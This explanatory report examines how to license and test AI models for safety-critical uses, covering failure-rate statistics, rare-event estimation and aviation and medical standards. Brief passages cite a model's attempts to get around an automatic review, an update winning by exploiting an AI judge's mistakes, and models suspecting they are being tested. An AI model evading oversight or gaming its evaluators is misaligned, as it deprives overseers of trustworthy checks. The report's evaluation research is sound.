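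The evidence for that reversal is thin. With a weight of 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people had that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance on those questions, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, roughly 61%. That gap could be partly chance because the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes nearly all the credit for making fewer errors. The result therefore suggests that each GPT-4 error was slightly more surprising, not that GPT-4 would do more harm overall. More importantly, people expected each model to get right most of the questions it got wrong.

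All eight models are now obsolete, but later studies also found that people misjudge AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI model's. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) carried their expectations from one task to the next, even when the tasks had little in common. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. These studies suggest that an afternoon's trial, which may be a reasonable way to judge a job applicant, is a poor way to judge a model. They don't settle whether people misjudge stronger models more.

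### What happens between checks

The rules on recent landings and minimum shifts exist because people's skills fade. A model keeps its skills as long as its stored parameters stay fixed, but an employer that uses a model over the internet may not control when they change. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing the First Exam in the summer of 2026, but Google retired it and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before they could evaluate it. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that an agent's performance can also drift when its tools, data or surrounding workflow change. A fixed model can also go out of date. Reactor operators have to keep up with changes to their plant's design and procedures, and a model used there would need a way to do so too.

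Models are also poor at recognising tasks that are beyond them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that all the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could do. They remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, became much less so. Models that did better on the tasks were typically no better at predicting which ones they would fail. Doctors' confidence is also a weak guide, as the previous section described, so it isn't safe to assume that people know their limits either.

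Where possible, aviation rules avoid relying on pilots to judge their own limits. A co-pilot with fewer than 100 hours on an aircraft type normally has to leave takeoffs and landings to the captain when visibility is three quarters of a mile or less, or the crosswind is above 15 knots. An employer could restrict a model's work in the same way, but only if some visible feature identifies the difficult cases. Crosswind is easy to measure, but nobody yet has an equally good measure of which prescriptions a model will get wrong.

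Responsibility is harder to transfer to a model. A British doctor must tell the senior doctor who oversees their revalidation about complaints and serious incidents, and the NRC considers past reprimands when an operator applies to renew a licence. Someone who could lose a career has a reason to double-check a dose or admit to being exhausted. Developers can train a model to be cautious, but it has no career to lose, so the people and companies that build and use it have to take responsibility. *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends deciding in advance who is accountable for harm, which tools an agent may use and which actions need approval.

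Withdrawing approval is also more disruptive for a widely used model than for a doctor. If the General Medical Council strikes off a doctor, that doctor's patients need someone else, but if a regulator withdraws a model that a thousand hospitals use, they all lose it on the same day. This gives everyone involved a reason to hesitate before withdrawing it.

### Where a model is easier to check

A model doesn't get tired, so a morning test result should still hold at the end of a night shift. It needs no limit on weekly hours, although Zhao's experiments suggested that very long tasks can lower its accuracy.

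It is also much easier to test a model many times than a person. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers from 18 models, compared with 1,260 from their human raters. A pilot may practise an engine failure a few times a year, but a tester could give a model thousands of versions of the same emergency, with different weather, faults and instrument readings, and repeat each one to see whether the response varies. An airline can't re-examine a pilot in the same state they were in before a crash, but a tester could keep a copy of the approved model and replay a case on it after an accident.

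Testing a model is cheap, but publishing the questions can make the results unreliable, because a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or not. Kelly and colleagues therefore published only 112 of their 544 prompts. A licensing exam for models would also need private questions, and its owner would have to replace any that leaked.

### Requalification after an update

A model would have to requalify after changes to the system as well as at regular intervals. An airline pilot who moves to a significantly different variant of an aircraft needs training in the differences, even if the last proficiency check was a week ago. For a model, the equivalent changes include new parameters, new instructions, different tools and a lower reasoning setting, which can make a model noticeably less reliable. Even a model that hasn't been updated would need periodic retests, because patients, medicines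 and procedures change.

A model's test could adapt the checks used for people. The written examination would become a private random sample of recent cases, each run several times. The simulator check would become a set of rare emergencies, because a random sample would mostly miss them. For the line check, the new version could process live cases alongside the existing system for a few weeks without acting on them, while experts compared the results.

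A higher average score is not enough to approve an update. As the altered puzzles showed, a newer model can solve more problems overall and still fail some that its predecessor got right. People who had learned where they could trust the older model would not expect those new failures. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a gate for blocking updates that only appear to improve the model, and evaluates it on past clinical data. One method it cites, by Zhang, Wu and Qian, checks each group of cases separately for a drop in performance and falls back on the old version if it finds one. Another, by Balachandran, uses expert grading only where the two versions disagree. If they give the same answer on 950 of 1,000 cases, experts need to judge only the other 50 to find out which version is better.

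The people who choose an update should not be the only ones who evaluate it. Some developers now use an AI judge to pick the better of two versions, and a version can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that manufacturers choose this way. It also notes that a 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration suggests repeating benchmark tests on modified devices but doesn't specify what evidence an update chosen by an AI judge needs.

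Repeated attempts need limits as well. An applicant who fails the reactor operator licensing exam has to wait two months and show evidence of more training before trying again, but a developer could submit 20 slightly different versions of a model in a day. If each version were inadequate but had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. An examiner could use new questions for each attempt, account for earlier failures when setting the pass mark, and require the developer to explain what had changed.

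A pilot who fails a check stops flying, and a colleague takes over. If an updated model fails, the simplest replacement is the version that last passed, so a hospital or airline would need a guarantee that its supplier will keep that version running. Without that guarantee, the version could become unavailable, as happened with the version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that the First Exam tested.

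## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

A system has to get about 3,000 cases right in a row before a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. For a rate of one in a million, it takes about 3 million. Running that many tests costs far less for language models than for aircraft or cars, but testers often learn less than they would from the same number of independent, realistic cases, because many runs repeat the same question and the questions may differ from those the model will face in use.

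### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

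If a system completes $n$ independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have failed at least once in those trials more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A failure during the test raises the bound, which becomes the failure rate at which the system would have that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. For rare failures, the bound is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two.

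| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (540,000 years) | 6.3 billion hours (720,000 years) |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI systems that control simulated robots, includes a similar calculation. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

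A tester who planned 3,000 trials can't extend the test to 4,700 after one failure unless the plan set the rules for extensions in advance. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of passing the original test, but about a 7.6% chance if the tester allows the extension.

Systems that meet the limit often fail these tests too. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, a system that fails once in 2,000 meets it but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs a system that fails much less often than the limit allows.

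Such tests are practical for many human benchmarks. The pharmacists whom Flynn, Barker and Carnahan observed made about one clinically important error per 900 prescriptions, so a model would need to handle about 2,700 prescriptions without such an error to show that it does no worse. The human figure is uncertain because it rests on only five errors. The pharmacists' true rate could be anywhere from about one in 2,800 to one in 380.

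### What a perfect benchmark score rules out

A model that answers all 300 questions on a benchmark correctly probably fails on less than 1% of such questions. The score can't show whether the model fails once in 1,000 questions or once in 10,000, because a model would get a perfect score 74% of the time at the first rate and 97% of the time at the second. A hospital that used the model for 300,000 cases a month would have about 300 failures at the first rate and about 30 at the second.

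When a system passes every test, doubling the number of tests only halves the highest failure rate it could plausibly still have. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into formal engineering models, revising each one until a checking program accepts it. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, which rules out only failure rates above about 0.5%.

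Developers sometimes report such results as a rate of zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 0.0% for attempts by GPT-6 Astra to get around an automatic review. That figure means little without the number of samples. The paper also cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misbehaved in a particular way in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930 runs.

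### Why testing alone falls short

The classic arguments concern aircraft software, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

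Engineers can try to save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program that, after six repairs, failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But a feasible test can't confirm that the failures are independent. If a common cause made two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely miss it, and the engineers would think the system was hundreds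 of times more reliable than it was.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

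of running for another $t$ hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. Even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion clean hours.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a tester would need a lot of it. After 1,000 hours of testing, a tester can give a system even odds of running a million hours without failure only if they practically believed that from the start. A developer's good record doesn't justify that much confidence. If a method has produced an adequate system in all of its first ten projects, an observer who began with no opinion of the method should still give the eleventh system a one-in-12 chance of being inadequate.

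The best-known application of this argument to AI is about driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

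A fleet that drives far enough to test its safety will probably have some fatal crashes. If driverless cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars would need more than 500 years to drive that far.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like this rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the 11 billion miles, because the cars would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But if the cars had half the human death rate, the formula would give 1.1 billion miles and only about six deaths, too few for the approximation to be accurate.

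### What other evidence can add

Testers can learn faster by counting less serious events. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matched the human rate, which would take two months. But inferring deaths from injuries assumes that the two occur in the same proportion for machines as for people. American roads had about 70 reported injuries for every death, and a car that avoided minor collisions but sometimes failed to brake at high speed could have far fewer injuries per death. Testers of a model that recommends doses could likewise count small errors as well as dangerous ones, but the proportion of small to dangerous errors might also differ between the model and people.

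Fast computers have also made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*. They reject the fixed limit on what testing can show that some readers had drawn from their earlier work, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. But they argue that as tests get longer, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the method of judging answers can be trusted.

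A small doubt about whether a simulator is realistic can limit what even a very large number of tests can show. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, and that this omission would make the system fail in one of every 100 cases. Even if the system never failed otherwise, its expected failure rate would be one in 10,000, and more runs on the same simulator would not reduce it.

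Many language models would need less testing than flight-control software because they would be used less often. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their requirement, but one that handles one input an hour needs only about 32 years. They set aside systems with so few inputs because engineers don't usually class them as real-time systems, the subject of their paper. But a model that advises on one difficult case an hour would have just as few inputs, and its developer can test thousands of copies at once.

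Someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. A pharmacist who checked one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to check 3 million. An automatic judge is faster, but if it wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms that people have to investigate. If it also accepts some bad answers, the test may record no failures even though some occurred. Testing on this scale is therefore most useful where a program can check the result exactly.

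### When 100,000 runs count as 100

The rule of three applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a model makes an error on one children's prescription in 100 and one adult prescription in 10,000. If children account for 1% of the test cases, the overall error rate is about one in 5,000. In a hospital where they account for 20% of prescriptions, it is about one in 480. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines a model's reliability for a stated mix of tasks, and assumes that each new task is an independent draw from that mix.

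In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI explains that developers generally choose safety test prompts that are difficult, adversarial or likely to reveal severe failures. This helps them find problems, but the failure rate in these tests doesn't estimate how often users will encounter failures. OpenAI instead simulates deployment before release. It reports that models suspect they are being tested about as often in these simulations as in real use, which is not true of traditional evaluations.

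Repeated runs of one prompt add much less information than new prompts. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 1,000 times each and sees no failures. The rule of three appears to limit the failure rate to at most one in 33,000. But if the model always fails on certain prompts, the tester has only 100 independent observations, and the model could still fail on 3% of prompts. Running 100,000 different prompts once each would take the same number of runs and justify the one-in-33,000 bound, provided the prompts were a random sample of real cases.

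Even rewording a request can change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often small open models would comply with harmful requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated compliance rate of about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for a paraphrase with the same meaning. This was the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical rewording would change the rate less, but a million runs of the original wording without a failure would not have revealed the problem.

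### Errors in the answer key

A tester can measure rare failures only if errors in the answer key are even rarer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave the questions to several models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the key. One question stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags someone had, but the answer key gave two.

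Of 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 26 were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another had a wrong answer. After the 26 were removed and the answer was corrected, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. Faults in the benchmark caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, but only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions.

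Developers had tended to attribute the last few errors on such benchmarks to bad questions and move on to harder tests. Vendrow and colleagues showed that some of these errors were the models' own mistakes. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by six seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar questions with a prime number as the answer. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so these failures provide little evidence about current models, but a faulty answer key would hide a new model's rare failures in the same way.

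The cleaned benchmarks are too small to show that failures are rare. They have between 100 and 274 questions each, so even a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 3% on the smallest and 1.1% on the largest. Some bad questions probably remain, because the researchers did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the answer key.

### When the count restarts

An updated model is a new system, so its count of failure-free trials starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

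Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 cases a day and its supplier updates the model every 60 days. If every case is correct, the hospital will have ruled out failure rates above one in 20,000 just as the supplier replaces the model. Results from the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two versions are, so it is hard to say how much the old results should count. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, a supplier needs to either test on a much larger scale or keep the model unchanged for longer.

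### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have recently developed ways to estimate how often a rare failure happens without waiting for it to happen. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 runs, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimated rate for the original is $50/500\times1/1000$, or one in 10,000. Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

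Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these could be false alarms, because another AI model judged the answers, and mistakenly flagging one in 10,000 answers would be enough to flag 63% of requests. But the judge flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain little of Llama's result, unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers.

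Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between a model before and after safety training to reverse the training's effect, and push further in the same direction, until the failure is common enough to measure. They calculate how fast the rate is changing and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. For example, if a failure occurs in 10% of runs at four steps from that model and becomes ten times rarer with each step back, that model's rate is one in 100,000. In their tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 judged runs were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, which could take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

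Both methods depend on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can become very unstable if the altered model seldom produces some of the original's failures. If none of those failures appear in the sample, the estimate will be too low and nothing will alert the tester. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample from the original model instead, repeatedly shifting sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. This works only if they can recognise such answers early.

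These methods would be hard for a hospital or airline to use on a commercial model, because they generally require access to its internal workings or token probabilities. They also estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already defined, usually for a given prompt, so they can't measure how often a failure happens if the tester hasn't thought of it.

If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a test of 100 prompts will almost certainly contain no dangerous ones, but 10,000 users who send one prompt each have a 63% chance of sending at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the risk across a whole deployment by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test to the riskiest among many more. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. Angell and colleagues made accurate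 forecasts with this approach on prompts they had held back, but most of those prompts were paraphrases of requests already in the test, which are much easier to forecast than new kinds of request.

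## What do safety standards require before a system goes into service?

Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its developer usually has to list the ways it could hurt someone, set a limit on how often each may happen, and show that the design stays within those limits. For aircraft equipment, the strictest limit is about one failure per billion flight hours. Regulators and standards bodies are adapting this process to systems that learn from data, but the draft aviation standard for machine learning does not cover today's language models, and the EU law that will apply to some uses of them sets no maximum error rate.

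### From intended use to a list of hazards

The process starts with a statement of the system's purpose and the operating conditions in which people may use it. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), suggests asking developers which decisions a system may influence, what the limits of its use are, and what it should not be used for.

In an invented example, a hospital wants a language model to draft drug orders for adults on general wards, with checks before any order reaches a patient. The operating conditions exclude children, intensive care and chemotherapy. Other software has to block requests for these cases, since the model might not detect that they are outside its limits.

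Engineers then list the hazards. To avoid thinking only of familiar failures, they can apply a set of guide words to each step of a task. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial control equipment, lists "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late" among its guide words. For the drug orders, "reverse" might suggest an order to stop a medicine that the doctor meant to start, "other than" might suggest an order for a drug with a similar name, and "late" might suggest an antibiotic that arrives after an infection has spread. A benchmark of typical prescriptions could easily contain none of these errors.

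### How rare is rare enough?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, grades equipment failures by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a maximum acceptable probability for each grade.

| Grade | Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
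| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These figures are orders of magnitude, so a manufacturer that calculates three catastrophic failures per billion hours could still pass. The document is guidance, so manufacturers can propose other ways to comply with the underlying regulation. The FAA considers such calculations too uncertain to prove by themselves that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently rare, and generally expects engineering judgment and other analysis as well.

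The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing up a larger allowance. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the allowance:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100}=10^{-9}\text{ per hour}.$$

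If all airliners of one type fly a total of 50 million hours over the type's service life, a failure at this limit has about a 5% chance of happening to at least one of them. Pilot licensing rules contain no comparable number.

Many factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Pepperl+Fuchs gives separate limits for systems that are needed at most once a year and those that are needed more often.

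| Level | Acts once a year or less: dangerous failures per demand | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

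An emergency valve may sit unused for years, so what matters is whether it works when the plant needs it. Suppose such a valve develops a hidden fault once in a million hours on average, and staff test it every year (8,760 hours). A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the valve is broken at any given moment is about

$$10^{-6}\times\frac{8{,}760}{2}\approx 0.0044,$$

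or one in 230, which is within SIL 2. Monthly tests would cut it to about one in 2,700, which is within SIL 3. Frequent testing helps because staff repair the valve whenever they find it broken. A language model's weakness is there from the first day, and testing does nothing to reduce it unless someone acts on the result.

A company may have to make a system safer even if it already meets its numerical target, provided the company can do so cheaply. English law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have done so (Ladkin, 2008).

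### Dividing the rate among the parts

Suppose the model in the invented hospital gets one draft in 100 wrong, and one wrong draft in 10 would harm the patient. The hospital will tolerate one harmful order per million. If the later checks miss a share $m$ of the harmful drafts, then

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10}\times m\le\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\le\frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

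The checks can miss no more than one harmful draft in 1,000. If a better model made a tenth as many harmful errors, the checks could miss one in 100 without letting more harmful drafts through. The hospital could also stop using the model for the most dangerous drugs, which would lower the share of wrong drafts that do harm.

Before any checks, the model produces one harmful draft per 1,000. The American pharmacists in Flynn, Barker and Carnahan's study made clinically important errors at a similar rate, about one per 900 prescriptions. The invented target is about a thousand times stricter than that, although the pharmacists were dispensing drugs, not ordering them.

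Dividing the rate also makes testing easier. By the rule of three from the previous section, the hospital would need about 3 million orders without a harmful one to show that the whole system causes fewer than one harmful order per million. To show that the checks miss fewer than one harmful draft in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 harmful drafts, all caught, and it can plant those itself. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, which tend to look plausible, so the hospital would need to include real errors from earlier trials.

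The rating also depends on whether failures are counted per case or per hour. A check that misses one case in 1,000 appears to fall between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But if the hospital drafts 1,000 orders a day, a harmful draft reaches the checks about once a day, so the hourly limits apply. Missing one in 1,000 of those drafts lets through one harmful order per million, or one every 24,000 hours, which is about four times the rate allowed by SIL 1, the lowest level.

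The hospital would also need to grade harmful orders by severity, using something like the FAA's grades, and set a much lower limit on the rate of orders that could cause a fatal overdose than on the rate of those that could cause a rash.

### Planning for failure

The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic. With narrow exceptions, it will not accept a calculation that a part is too reliable to need this protection. If a hospital followed the same rule, no test score would justify sending a model's potentially fatal orders straight to patients.

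Designers usually need to combine several kinds of protection. They can add backups, isolate systems so that one failure doesn't cause another, warn the crew, make parts easy to inspect, and leave a margin for conditions nobody foresaw. They can also design parts to fail in ways that do little damage.

For a routine drug order, the safe state is to issue no order and alert a doctor. But the delay may harm a patient with a spreading infection, so the hospital needs a limit on missing orders as well as wrong ones. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers rely more on backups that keep it flying.

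Protections can also fail without anyone noticing. The takeoff alarm on Northwest Airlines Flight 255, described in an earlier section, had no electrical power when the crew needed it. FAA rules require manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. Similarly, a hospital would need to confirm every day that its dose-checking software is running and has the current list of drugs.

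### Why older software standards fit learned systems badly

Software does not wear out, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate the way they would for a valve. Aviation standards instead set rules for how developers build it. They assign software a level from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where an error would not affect safety, and require more thorough checks where an error could do more harm.

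Those checks depend on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. For example, a conventional prescribing program might be required to halve the dose if kidney function is below a set value. A reviewer can find the lines that do this, test them on both sides of the threshold, and look for any code that doesn't correspond to a requirement.

A language model has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no particular group of them is the kidney rule. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that existing certification assumes people designed the software so that other people could understand it. In machine learning, the computer produces the detailed design, and engineers can't trace it directly to what the system is supposed to do.

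Developers can still write requirements for a learned system as a whole, such as a maximum error rate for patients with failing kidneys, but they have to rely much more on tests and on evidence about the training data. A pharmacist has no line-by-line specification either, but an examiner can assume much more about how a person's skills carry over from one case to another.

### What regulators and standards bodies are writing instead

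The first version of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use the standard where a failure would be worse than "major" on the FAA's scale. SAE and EUROCAE describe this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also suits statistical testing, because a simulator can feasibly run the about 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours.

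Today's leading language models are trained partly with reinforcement learning, so this first version does not cover them. SAE and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026, after a ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A later version is due to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

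EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) and published a new draft of its broader guidance in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In September, EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies it wanted to discuss with industry.

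Under an EASA principle that would be useful in the hospital, an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output without doing so, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. A pharmacist can verify the tool's draft by working out each dose from the patient's record. A pharmacist who just reads the draft and finds it reasonable is partly relying on it.

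The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in the safety-related electronics of road vehicles, in December 2024. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for performance, so developers have to justify their own. Neither standard is specifically about language models, though both could apply to one inside a vehicle.

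The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to the device's AI, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan can cover a language model in a medical device, but the manufacturer would find it hard to describe in advance a switch to a future model that nobody has tested yet.

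Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article doesn't define an appropriate level for particular systems, such as one that ranks job applicants or one that helps diagnose cancer. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

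Article 15 covers a language model when someone builds it into a high-risk system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes alongside duties under a Californian law. These duties concern catastrophic and "systemic" risks, so a hospital would learn little from a developer's compliance about how often a model gets a dose wrong.

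| Standard or rule | Field | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | Draft | Not in the first version |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposal | Still under discussion at EASA |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published | Only as part of a vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Driverless cars and similar products | Published | Only as part of such a product |
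| FDA change control plans | Medical devices | In use | If part of a medical device |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | If part of a high-risk system |

### Making the safety case

After testing, the developer combines the results into a safety case, the argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal to extend them to advanced AI, counts six British industries that use them.

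The hospital's safety case would begin with the claim that, on adult general wards, the system causes no more than one harmful order per million. To support this, the hospital would need to show that no more than one draft in 1,000 is harmful and that the checks miss no more than one harmful draft in 1,000. Each of these claims would need its own evidence, such as results from a random sample of the hospital's patients for the first and from the planted errors for the second. The safety case would also have to state its assumptions, for example that pharmacists have enough time to check each order. If the hospital later halved the number of pharmacists, it would then be clear which part of the argument had failed.

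AI developers have started to adopt the method for decisions about training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

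In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The safeguards include isolated computers during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

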